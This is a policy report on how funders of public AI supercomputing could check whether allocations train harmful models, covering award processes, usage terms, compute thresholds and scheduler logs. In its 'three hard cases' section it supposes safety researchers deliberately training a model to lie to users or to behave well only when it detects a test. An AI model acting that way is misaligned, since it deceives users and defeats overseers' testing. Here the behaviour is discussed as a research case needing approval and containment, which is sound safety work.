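# Preventing publicly funded compute from being used to train harmful AI models: the verification problem

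## How public computing time for AI is awarded

Several governments give researchers and companies free or subsidised time on supercomputers built for artificial intelligence (AI), to support ordinary science and product development. Applicants describe their project in a few pages, and those whom reviewers approve receive a fixed amount of computing time on a machine that somebody else runs. The same chips can train a model to read medical scans or to break into computer networks, and the public body that pays often has little beyond the applicant's own description to tell the two apart. The verification problem is how that body could check what a model is being trained to do.

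### Training, GPU-hours and FLOP

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. During training, software repeatedly passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is training that starts from an existing model and uses a smaller, more specialised body of data, usually with a small fraction of the original computing time. The term "training run" covers both, since both produce a new model. During inference, the model produces answers and its parameters stay fixed.

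Most publicly funded AI work runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once. Funders measure computing time in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not the project uses it. An allocation is a fixed amount of computing time that a funder awards to a named project for a limited period.

GPU-hours measure the chip time a project reserved. Researchers measure the work the chips did in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and usually describe the size of a training run by its total FLOP. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, an early estimate from a Georgetown University research centre, allows a rough conversion between the two units. It puts one group of public machines at 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second, equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip therefore performs roughly 7.5 × 10^14 operations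 a second, or at most 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP in a GPU-hour if it never waits for data. Real jobs fall well short of that.

### Three programmes at the end of 2026

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Its pilot matches projects with computers that universities, government laboratories and companies run. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) reports that the pilot began in January 2024 with 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 1 September 2026) reported that NSF had awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. By then the pilot had served about 900 research teams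 and educators.

The new centre coordinates the providers, runs a single web portal and supports users. NSF ruled out in advance funding it to buy or operate the hardware that projects run on, so the providers keep control of the chips. American terms of access are unusually open to change at present. NSF asked the centre to set security requirements for users and providers, but these are not settled. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) describes the centre as still defining how a permanent resource will work, and notes that the award behind ACCESS, NSF's broader programme for sharing out supercomputer time, ends in 2027. NAIRR also lacks permanent status in law, though senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to grant it, as MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* mentions.

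The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of machines that the state pays for and universities run. The government's overview, *AI Research Resource*, now lists Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and Zenith, at Cambridge. Isambard-AI has long been the larger machine, with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Older descriptions of the programme still name Dawn, Cambridge's previous AIRR machine. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency, replaced Dawn with the new Zenith in its entry-level call on 15 October 2026, according to the update notes to its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

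In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body that acquires supercomputers and allocates time on them, offers access through AI Factories, which are support centres built around machines suited to AI. EuroHPC JU (2026) counted 19 AI Factories and 12 procured supercomputers. Supercomputing centres in the member states house and operate the machines. The Joint Undertaking manages only the European Union's share of the time, which PRACE, a European supercomputing partnership, put at 35 to 50 per cent of capacity for the earlier systems. One machine can therefore serve several funders, and a funder that knows all about its own projects may know nothing about the others running on the same machine.

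The table gives typical award sizes. The UK figures come from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Most of the European figures come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a Czech briefing published by the National Competence Centre in HPC in late 2025.

| Route | Intended for | Size of allocation | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR Start-Up | First tests on one machine | Capped, varies by machine | Up to 3 months |
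| NAIRR Research | Most research projects | No standard size; 50,000 GPU-hours in a sample request | Up to 12 months |
| UK Gateway | New users, testing | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months |
| UK Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months |
| UK AI Open Access | Large projects in priority sciences | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months |
| EuroHPC Playground | Small firms, new users | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months |
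| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Firms that know supercomputers | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1 to 3 months |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | High-impact industrial AI | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Researchers, EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours (a node is one server, usually with several GPUs) | 6 months |

Many awards are far smaller than the largest. The biochemist David Baker received 5,000 hours on a Texas machine, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. An award at the upper end, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would keep 160 chips running continuously for a year or occupy all of Isambard-AI for eleven days, though the government's *AI open access call* imposes usage quotas that spread the work out. At the conversion rate above, such an award could supply at most about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.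 CSET put all the time allocated in the early NAIRR pilot at 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The life of an allocation

A university group that wants to train a model on medical scans can apply to NAIRR for computing time. The principal investigator, who applies and is responsible for everyone on the project, submits a description of at most three pages. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) lists what the description must contain: the scientific goal, an estimate of the computing needed, the support the group wants, and the names of all team members, including students. The estimate must name the models, software and datasets. These statements are the project's declaration, which shows the funder what the group says it will do and who is making those claims.

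The funder also learns how much computing the plan should take. One sample request that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent starts from an earlier run that took about 500 GPU-hours, plans some 200 runs across four tasks, and arrives at 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on a second kind of chip. They list failing to connect the request to the planned computation as a common pitfall. These estimates are meant to prevent waste, but they also give the funder a fairly specific forecast of how the computing time will be used, since 200 runs of a few hundred GPU-hours each look nothing like one run that uses the whole allocation.

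Two or more reviewers then read the proposal, in a roughly monthly cycle. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the six criteria: fit with the programme's focus areas, readiness, technical feasibility, need for the machine, the team's experience, and the resource estimate. This gives the funder an expert opinion on whether the project makes sense and the group could carry it out. None of the criteria covers how the finished model could be misused.

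Practice varies elsewhere. The UK's *AI open access call* includes ethical or responsible research among its four criteria. Applicants each review up to five other proposals, from pools arranged so that their scores cannot affect their own ranking. For UKRI's 10,000-hour Gateway awards, one member of the delivery team does a light-touch review. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) has no competitive selection, and staff check eligibility and technical fit within two working days. That is reasonable for a first experiment with 5,000 GPU-hours, but the funder learns almost nothing about what the compute will be used for.

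If the reviewers approve, a NAIRR committee with a representative of every provider picks a machine and may change the amount of computing time. Applicants hear the decision within three months. NAIRR publishes the investigator's name and affiliation, the project's title and abstract, and the resources awarded, so outsiders can see what the project was approved to do. In the UK, the project lead receives an offer letter with the terms and conditions, and accepts them by logging in and using the machine.

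Next the operator, the organisation that runs the machine, sets up accounts, which takes one to three weeks at NAIRR. The programmes require institutional email addresses, and UKRI requires a separate address for each team member that clearly identifies the person by name. These addresses link each account to an employer, but the funder still can't confirm that the person who later logs in is the person the account was created for.

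To start work, a user writes a short script that names the program to run and requests a number of chips for a length of time. The user submits this job to the scheduler, the software that queues requests and starts each one when chips become free. The scheduler doesn't need information about the program's purpose. An hour of computing uses the same amount of the allocation whether it is spent on training or inference, and whether the program uses the declared dataset or another one. The operator's usage log records who ran each job, when, on how many chips and for how long, but the funder needs only the total for its bookkeeping.

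The investigator submits brief progress reports during the project and a final report at the end. EuroHPC JU likewise requires a report once the allocation ends, and asks users to acknowledge the machine in their publications. From these documents the funder learns what the group found, or chose to write up. The same person wrote the application, so the funder has only the project's own account of what the computing time was for, along with a count of the hours used.

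### Who controls the hardware

The process described so far involves four parties. The funder pays and sets the conditions. The operator controls the machine, its software and its logs. The principal investigator decides what to run. The home institution employs the investigator and vouches for their email address. It is often the only party with ordinary authority over the people involved, though it may have no contact with the machine.

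How directly a funder controls the chips depends on how it provides them. Some machines belong to government laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, for example, posts the NAIRR call in ALCF's *NAIRR Program* and offers several experimental AI systems through the pilot. The laboratory's staff control the hardware and the Department of Energy oversees them, but the NSF-led programme that grants the hours is a separate organisation from the laboratory that logs them.

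University-run machines are the most common kind in the UK and American programmes. The British government and UKRI paid for Zenith, but the University of Cambridge designed and operates it, and the University of Bristol does the same for Isambard-AI. University staff install the system software, keep the records and can cancel a job, so a funder that wants to know what ran must ask them. When a Bristol researcher uses Isambard-AI, the university operating the machine is also the researcher's employer, so it would be reporting on its own staff.

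With commercial cloud credits, the funder buys time in a private data centre or a company donates it. The UK's *Cloud access call* of July 2026 offered about 20 small and medium-sized firms up to £400,000 of credits each, to spend with approved providers. The Hartree Centre, a public research centre, distributes the credits, which adds another party. In the US, Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) announced a donation of one million H100 hours. The cloud company owns the chips and controls the building, while its customer usually controls most of the software on the rented servers, much more than a supercomputer's users do. The funder controls neither the hardware nor the software, and without a special agreement it may learn only how quickly the credits are being spent.

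### Who must be convinced of what

The funder needs to be convinced that the hours it gave a named project went to the computation the project declared, and that no dangerous model came out of them. It may later have to convince a minister or a legislature of the same things. It has doubts about the principal investigator and anyone else who can use the project's accounts. The operator, whose main job is to keep the machine running and its users working, holds most of the evidence.

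Verifying how a project used public computing time involves at least three questions, though people often treat them as one: whether the project trained a model, whether that training was what it had declared, and whether the resulting model is harmful. The answers can differ, since a project could carry out the training it declared and still produce a harmful model.

A careless group trains the model it declared, so its records match its declaration exactly, but it doesn't check what else the model can do. NAIRR requires projects to make their research products openly available. This rule is sensible for science, but it may lead the group to publish a model that nobody has examined for danger.

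A project can also depart from its declaration, for example by winning computing time for medical imaging and using it for something else. Comparing the declared work with the actual work would reveal this, but a mismatch doesn't prove malice. A group that replaces a failed method partway through has also departed from its declaration, and most funders would approve.

An applicant may also declare dangerous work openly, perhaps sincerely believing it is valuable. For example, a group might propose a model that predicts which mutations would help a virus to spread, and justify it as vaccine research. Every later check of the machine would find only the work described in the application. Someone therefore has to review the application for potential harm before the award, but NAIRR's published criteria do not require this.

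Finally, when an account is stolen, the principal investigator is honest and the declaration is true, but a stranger is using the computing hours. The funder therefore needs to establish who ran the jobs. The investigator can help and may well notice the theft first, because hours are disappearing from an allocation that the group had budgeted run by run.

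## What counts as a harmful training run

A funder has to define a dangerous model before it can check whether its computing time produced one. The definition determines which evidence could settle the question. For example, an operator can inspect training data while the run is still going, but nobody can observe at that point a crime that someone will commit with the finished model two years later.

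### Where the harm lies

A training run can be harmful because of the data it uses, what the finished model can do, the developer's purpose, or how people later use the model.

Some data are harmful in themselves. Possessing images of child abuse is a crime whatever the holder does with them, and stealing medical records wrongs the patients whether or not a model is trained on them. Other data, such as published virus genomes or lists of past software flaws, are harmless to own but can teach a model something dangerous. Either way, the data usually exist before the run begins, and the chips must be able to read them during training. This makes data easier to examine than a capability or a motive, as long as the operator has the right to inspect them and has access to someone who understands them.

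A capability is something the model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software or proposing changes that make a toxin more potent. When a project trains a model from scratch, the model starts without the capability and develops it as the software adjusts the parameters. Training programs usually save copies of the parameters at intervals, so a tester could examine one before the run ends, but a capability that is missing halfway through may still appear by the end. When a project fine-tunes an existing model, much of the capability may be present before the run starts, so the tester has to compare the model before and after to learn what the run added.

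The developer has a purpose before, during and after the run, but it can't be observed in the computation, because the chips do the same arithmetic for a vaccine laboratory as for someone developing a poison. An investigator can find evidence of the purpose in the proposal, in messages between colleagues, and in the tests the group uses to measure its progress. This evidence may be misleading, and the purpose may change later, for instance when another company buys the start-up that trained the model.

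Misuse after release has not happened yet when the model is being trained. At most there is a plan to release the model, and the funder can ask about that plan and attach conditions to it.

To be useful, a definition must be something a funder can state before the award and somebody can test afterwards. One candidate is that a training run is harmful if it gives a model a capability that the funder named in advance as dangerous, unless the funder approved that capability together with a way of containing it. Under this definition, the data and the purpose count as evidence of what the model will be able to do, though using illegal data would still be a breach in itself. The definition also covers careless but well-meaning groups, which a definition based on purpose would miss. Its drawback is that the funder has to list the capabilities and say how a tester would recognise each one.

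### What current terms forbid

The terms users accept today contain no such list. They mainly require that the work be lawful and match the approved project.

Version 1.4 of the acceptable use policy for the American programme, ACCESS (2025), requires users to promise not to use the machines for financial gain or any unlawful purpose. They must comply with export control law and with HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. Their work must be consistent with the goals in their allocation request. Allocations are for open research intended for publication, and they also support teaching. Users accept these conditions again every 12 months. The policy has no clause on military work, so an unclassified defence project that kept to the goals in its request and planned to publish would not breach the policy by being military.

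The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI form a contract with the user's institution, which agrees to use the machine only for the project it described. They exclude commercial use and "illegal or immoral purposes", with examples ranging from theft and money-laundering to terrorism and violence. "Immoral" covers more than illegal acts, and the university could plausibly invoke it against somebody building a weapon. However, most of the examples fit misuse of a computer account better than training a model.

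Other Isambard clauses allow users to take data from a dataset only with its owner's explicit or implied permission. Users must comply with British and American export controls and, where relevant, the EU's AI Act and any British laws on AI. The university accepts no responsibility for ensuring that their work complies with AI law. Users may not do work classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest British security classification, which rules out secret defence projects but not military research as such. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the machine, repeats the ban on anything outside the scope of the project award.

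The strictest military clause covers Discoverer, a EuroHPC machine in Sofia. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) bars users from designing, developing or analysing weapons or military systems. The ban extends to dual-use applications, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, if the intended end-use is military. No one may later apply a project's results to military purposes without legal and written authorisation, so the restriction still applies after a model leaves the machine. Users must also keep their computing and stored datasets within the approved scope and get written approval before any material change. They may not misrepresent the project's purpose, data sources or intended results.

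In Finland, LUMI (2026) permits use only for the purposes for which it granted access and forbids any illegal activity. Users must make their research results public unless the parties agree otherwise, for instance in a commercial contract. These general terms have no military clause, but in a binding annex on exports, LUMI (2026) warns that computed results can themselves be dual-use items. Users also promise not to transfer software, results or expertise to countries under export restrictions. A trained model is a computed result, so the annex can cover it. Export law mainly governs where a model goes and who receives it, so it does little about a dangerous model that stays in the country.

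| Terms | Unlawful use | Work outside the project | Commercial use | Military use | Dangerous model capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS | Forbidden | Forbidden | No use for financial gain | No clause | None named |
| University of Bristol, for Isambard-AI | Forbidden, as are "immoral purposes" | Forbidden | Forbidden | No general ban; nothing above OFFICIAL | None named |
| Kolev, for Discoverer | Forbidden | Forbidden, including unrelated datasets | Civilian uses only, by contract | Forbidden | None named |
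| LUMI | Forbidden | Forbidden | By agreement | No general ban; export law applies | None named |

A project could therefore openly propose to train a model on virus genomes, win approval, use lawful data and still produce a model that helps people make a pathogen more dangerous. On most readings, it would have broken none of these rules. Discoverer's weapons clause might apply if the group intended the model for weapons, but not if it had only failed to test the model.

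The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ), near Munich, has project leaders sign its *Declaration of Compliance with German Export Control Regulation*, which lists research topics they must avoid, including nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles, and special equipment for intercepting communications. Generally accessible basic research is exempt. Such a list works for a project on a specific subject, such as missile aerodynamics, but a general-purpose language model isn't limited to one subject and may still be able to help with several of the listed topics.

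The usage policy of CLIMB, a British cloud service for microbial genomics, appears to have no clause specifically on dangerous biology, even though its users work on pathogens every day. CLIMB (2025) bans illegal activity and material that may incite terrorism, and it requires prior approval for work with export-controlled technology or data. It also bans creating viruses, but it lists them alongside malicious software, so it evidently means computer viruses.

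CSC's *Aitta Terms Of Use* (2026), which cover an AI service linked to LUMI, come closest to a capability clause. Users may not use the service to develop AI models that "could be used for prohibited military, weapons, or surveillance purposes". The test is what the model could do, regardless of its developer's intent. But Aitta's users send questions to ready-made models, so the clause does not govern an ordinary training allocation. The clause is also very broad. Almost any good language model could help somebody with unlawful surveillance, and the clause sets no capability threshold for the ban.

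A ban on unlawful use could fill the gap if the law itself named harmful kinds of model, as European law has begun to do. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes a new prohibition on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had to comply by 2 December 2026. The prohibition applies to firms that put such a system on the market without adequate safeguards, and to those who use one for these purposes. It shows that legislators can define a harmful system by what it produces. But because the duties begin with marketing and use, there may be no breach for a funder to act on while the model is still being trained on its machine.

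### Compute thresholds and their legal status

Legislators who wanted to regulate powerful models faced the same problem of defining danger in advance. As a proxy, they chose the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, which is easy to measure and tends to correlate with danger.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, a legal term for risks that are specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the EU market significantly. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model is less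 capable than its size suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

A lower European figure helps decide which models are "general-purpose", and so which providers must meet basic duties on documentation and copyright. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets it at 10^23 FLOP, for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The guidelines are not binding, and the figure is only indicative. A model above it may not count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it may still count if it can do many.

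The Commission had proposed a lower figure during its public consultation. It raised the figure after noticing that academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained several of the example models below 10^23 FLOP purely for research, and it considered these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The Act's definition also excludes models in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market. The European threshold therefore partly reflects a decision not to regulate the kind of people who use public supercomputers. That may be sensible for a market regulator, but a funder cannot assume that a model below the threshold is safe.

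Both European figures still apply. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, last updated in October 2026, records that legislators amended the Act that year. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the changes took effect on 27 July and did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since 2 August.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, RNA or protein sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) lists it as revoked. The biological threshold remains useful because a model can be dangerous in one field at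 a size that would be unremarkable in another.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that regulators rely on companies to report their own compute totals and have no independent technical means of confirming them. A public funder is in a better position because it has awarded a fixed number of GPU-hours, which limits how much computing the project can have done on the machine.

### What an allocation can buy

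To compare an award with a threshold, a funder has to convert GPU-hours into FLOP. A more realistic rate than CSET's ceiling of 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour comes from taking a chip with a peak near 10^15 FLOP per second and assuming that training uses 40 per cent of it:

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour

The table applies this rate to the awards and the thresholds. It assumes every machine has the same chips, which is only roughly true.

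| GPU-hours | What the figure represents | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | EuroHPC Playground award | 7 × 10^21 |
| 10,000 | Largest UK Gateway award | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 20,000 | Largest UK Rapid Access award | 2.9 × 10^22 |
| About 70,000 | EU indicator for general-purpose models; former US figure for biological models | 10^23 |
| 1.4 million | Largest UK AI Open Access award | 2 × 10^24 |
| 2.4 million | Largest EuroHPC Large Scale award | 3.5 × 10^24 |
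| About 7 million | EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 |
| About 70 million | Former US general figure | 10^26 |

Even the largest awards fall well short of 10^25 FLOP. To reach it, a single project would need all of Isambard-AI for about 53 days, or almost nine-tenths of the indicative budget of 8 million GPU-hours that the UK's *AI open access call* set for all its projects. A much smaller award, of 70,000 GPU-hours, would reach the threshold at which the old American order required a report on a biological model. That is towards the lower end of what the call offered, and the largest award could supply twenty times the threshold.

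The conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP is less exact than the table suggests, because a chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods) reports that the machine performs over 21 × 10^18 operations a second using low-precision 8-bit numbers. Spread over 5,448 chips, that is about 3.9 × 10^15 each, nearly four times the peak used in the calculation above. A project that sustained 40 per cent of that speed would reach 10^23 FLOP in about 18,000 GPU-hours, which is within a Rapid Access award. The largest Open Access award would supply nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP, still under the systemic-risk line. GPU-hours alone therefore determine the FLOP only to within a factor of about four, which matters a good deal for the biological figure but very little for the general ones.

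A threshold also applies to a single model, but a project may use its allocation to train hundreds. The sample NAIRR request covers about 200 runs and totals about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, but an average run would take 250 GPU-hours, or about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Converting the whole award to FLOP gives the most compute that the project could have used on one model. That is the right figure for a cautious funder, though it is usually far above what the group uses to train any one model.

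Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), by a common rule of thumb. Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or a little over three GPU-hours. That is less than a thousandth of a EuroHPC Playground award and about a twenty-thousandth of the biological threshold. Whether the result is dangerous depends on the original model and the content of the training data, neither of which can be determined from the number of GPU-hours.

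European law mostly leaves such work unregulated. The Commission regards someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the modifier cannot know or estimate that total, the threshold for an original model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP. This is about 2.3 million GPU-hours, which only the largest EuroHPC award would supply.

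### Is compute a good proxy?

The case for using compute to identify which training runs on a public machine deserve more care predates all these laws. In June 2022, Heim and Anderljung (2022), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, sent *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* to the task force planning the American resource. They argued that models tend to perform better when developers use more compute to train them. A more capable model has more uses, good and bad, so it deserves more care. Data matter too, but researchers have no agreed measure of data quality.

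They found that judging projects by their intended use was insufficient, because people often cannot predict what a system will do. Their example is an AI tool for discovering drugs, which somebody could repurpose to design toxic substances. The uses of a large general model are even harder to predict. Compute is a practical measure because the funder learns the figure from the application, before training begins, and can read it without understanding the science.

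The objections concern how well compute tracks danger. Ansari cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relation between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Ansari adds that capability increasingly comes from computing after training, when a model works longer on each answer. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that can make repeated attempts. The lower figure is about 700,000 GPU-hours, half of the largest UK award. If the example is even roughly right, the general thresholds are too high to be of much use to a funder assessing its own projects.

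A threshold based on compute alone also selects the wrong projects. It would include a weather-forecasting model and a chess-playing model, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, that the Commission's guidelines describe as too narrow to count as general-purpose. Fixed thresholds also become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months while the threshold has stayed the same, so a threshold meant for the most advanced models gradually covers ordinary ones. The Commission must adjust its figure when necessary, but this depends on someone noticing that an adjustment is needed.

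Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) identified one group that favours them if regulators implement them well, another that would avoid them as a poor measure of risk, and a third that would use them only alongside measures closer to the harm. Much of that debate concerns regulators, who want to pick out a few large companies from a whole industry, and compute works fairly well for that. A public funder, however, needs to pick out a few worrying projects that may be small, and nearly all its projects fall below the general thresholds.

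Funders should therefore give a model's subject at least as much weight as its size. Heim and Anderljung made a related point when they recommended different thresholds for different fields, because the best protein-folding models needed far less computing than the best language models. A funder has good reason to ask more questions about a request for 70,000 GPU-hours to train on biological sequences, but probably not about the same request for weather forecasting. Funders should use the number of GPU-hours to decide how much review a project gets, not as proof that the model is harmful.

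### Three hard cases

Suppose a laboratory asks for 200,000 GPU-hours to train a model that designs proteins for new medicines. The British government's call for large projects lists engineering biology and medical research among its priorities. Training the model would take about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have exceeded the old American threshold for biological models. The model would probably not count as general-purpose in Europe, because it generates protein sequences rather than ordinary language or pictures. Although its purpose is good and its data may all be public, a model that can design proteins to block receptors may also be able to design proteins that poison cells.

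Under the definition proposed above, the run is harmful only if the model acquires a capability on the funder's list, such as designing more potent toxins, without approval and containment. Biologists would have to write the list. They would also have to design the test, because an operator who watched every job would see the same computation whether or not the model acquired the capability. A convincing demonstration that the model can design a toxin would produce a design for one, so the funder would need testers it trusts with that design. Still, the laboratory would know before it started what it had to avoid, which it could not learn from any of the four sets of terms in the table.

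The second case is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. A safety group might teach a model to lie to its users, or to behave well only when it detects a test, to find out whether the group's methods can expose or correct the behaviour. This model's data and behaviour would look worse than those of almost anything else on the machine. But the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant that pays for Isambard-AI, puts AI safety research first among the machine's purposes. The university's *Schedule 4* describes the aim as research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety". A rule against every model that behaves badly would exclude research that the government bought the chips to support.

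This is why the definition exempts capabilities that the funder approved together with a means of containing them. BriCS already has a similar procedure for terrorist content. Researchers must get written permission from an ethics committee before handling it, and the university's security staff and the centre's director should then be told. A safety group could follow the same steps, declaring the misbehaviour it intends to create, where it will keep the model and when it will delete it. Isambard's users agree to share the useful results of their research, and the funder should make clear that they can do this by sharing their findings without the model's parameters.

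The third case is an ordinary language model that a university trains on lawful text and releases openly, as many public programmes encourage. Another group downloads it, fine-tunes it on a small collection of harmful material and uses the result for fraud or more serious harm. The model may have shown no dangerous capability when the university finished training it. The fine-tuning may need only a few GPU-hours on the second group's own computers, which would very probably keep it below the one-third threshold in European law. The original funder has no control over this second run and might never hear of it.

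The definition of a harmful training run can include capabilities that somebody could produce with a modest amount of further training. The university should expect some adaptation, since everyone in the field knows that people fine-tune open models. But if its run counted as harmful because of anything a stranger did later, every open release would carry that risk, and no funder could verify the run at the time. The funder would have to say what "modest" means, perhaps 1,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Before the release, testers would use up to that much compute trying to produce the capabilities on the list. For a project with 50,000 GPU-hours, this would add at most 2 per cent to the compute used. Somebody with better methods might still get further a year later, when the university could no longer withdraw the copies that others had downloaded.

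## What usage logs record and what they can prove

A funder checking how its GPU-hours were used will usually start with the operator's usage logs. Supercomputer centres keep these logs for billing and fault-finding, so they exist even where nobody has thought about dangerous models. They are good evidence of how much computing a project used but provide little evidence of what the computing was for.

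### One job, field by field

Slurm, a free scheduling program that Discoverer and many other supercomputers use, can save a record of every job in a database. Slurm's developer, SchedMD, lists more than a hundred fields in its manual page for *sacct*, the command that reads these records. None of the fields holds the training data, the model or the job's purpose.

The table shows the most useful fields for one job. The running time, chips, processors and memory come from a real job that Hafez (2025) posted to Slurm's mailing list in *Slurm Reporting Difference between sreport and sacct*. The other entries are invented.

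| Field | Entry | What it tells the funder |
|---|---|---|
| Account | project1234 | Which allocation paid for the job |
| User | jsmith | Which login submitted it |
| Start and end | 2 March, 09:00, to 4 March, 20:18 | The job ran for 213,480 seconds, or 59.3 hours |
| Allocated resources | 8 GPUs, 128 processors, 1,000 GB of memory, 2 nodes | What the scheduler reserved |
| Job name | finetune_v2 | What the user typed |
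| Submit line | sbatch run.sh | The name of the user's script |
| State and exit code | COMPLETED, 0 | The program ended without reporting an error |
| Disk traffic | 400 GB read, 96 GB written | How much data moved |

The account name links the job to an award, and so to a declaration. Discoverer creates exactly one Slurm account per project, and *Discoverer Use Policy (DUP)* (Kolev, 2026) bars users from charging a job to another project's account without authorisation.

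The times and the number of chips are the most reliable entries, because the scheduler allocates the chips. Eight GPUs reserved for 59.3 hours amount to 474.4 GPU-hours, though the job may have used less than it reserved. Slurm records GPUs only if the operator has told it to track them, as an administrator learned in *sacct cannot print GPU usage information* (Ole, 2021). Slurm can also store a measure of how busy the GPUs were, but Robertson (2024), in *Tracking GPU utilization with sacct*, could not find documentation of its units.

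The job name is free text. Kolev requires a "meaningful" one, which helps support staff trace problems, but Slurm does not check that the name matches the program. The submit line is a little more informative because it names a script. The script would show which program ran and perhaps which files it opened, but Slurm keeps a copy only if the operator turns that feature on.

The state and exit code describe how the program ended. A job that runs out of time gets the state TIMEOUT, even if it saved a usable model an hour earlier. Discoverer's *Computational resources allocation and accounting* warns users that Slurm cannot show why a job failed, and refers them to the job's output files.

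Disk traffic is weak evidence of what a job was computing. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 96 GB written to disk could be six saved copies of such a model. It could equally be the output of a weather simulation.

### Storage and network records

Operators also have records from the file system and the network. According to Kolev, Discoverer sets each project's storage quota at the amount in the approved application and does not raise it later. A project that declared a small dataset therefore can't keep a very large one on the machine.

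Network records show which outside addresses a machine exchanged data with, and how much. They are more useful when the funder can compare them with a list of approved locations. The University of Bristol has such a list for Isambard-AI, because users may send and receive data only at locations that they named in a due diligence assessment and that the university or UKRI approved. At Discoverer, Kolev reserves the right to analyse the details of network connections and, where necessary, the content that passes over them.

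CEA's *TGCC User Policy* (2025), which covers a large computing centre run by France's atomic energy commission, describes systems that log users' connections and the volume and nature of the files they store or exchange. The operator can learn more from the nature of the files than from their size, but neither shows what the users want them for.

The most informative material is probably in the project's own folders. Discoverer's users must back up active work at least every 48 hours, including saved parameters, settings, and the code or other information needed to restart it. An outside expert could learn far more from those files than from the job record, but the users hold the backups, and Discoverer may delete the project's folder on the machine 30 days after the project ends.

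### What operators keep and may inspect

By default, Slurm keeps job records forever. According to *slurmdbd.conf*, SchedMD's manual for the database settings, Slurm deletes them only if the operator sets a retention period, and then keeps no archive copy unless the operator turns on archiving. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, never deletes accounting data. It keeps system and network logs for a year, or indefinitely if they are part of an incident investigation.

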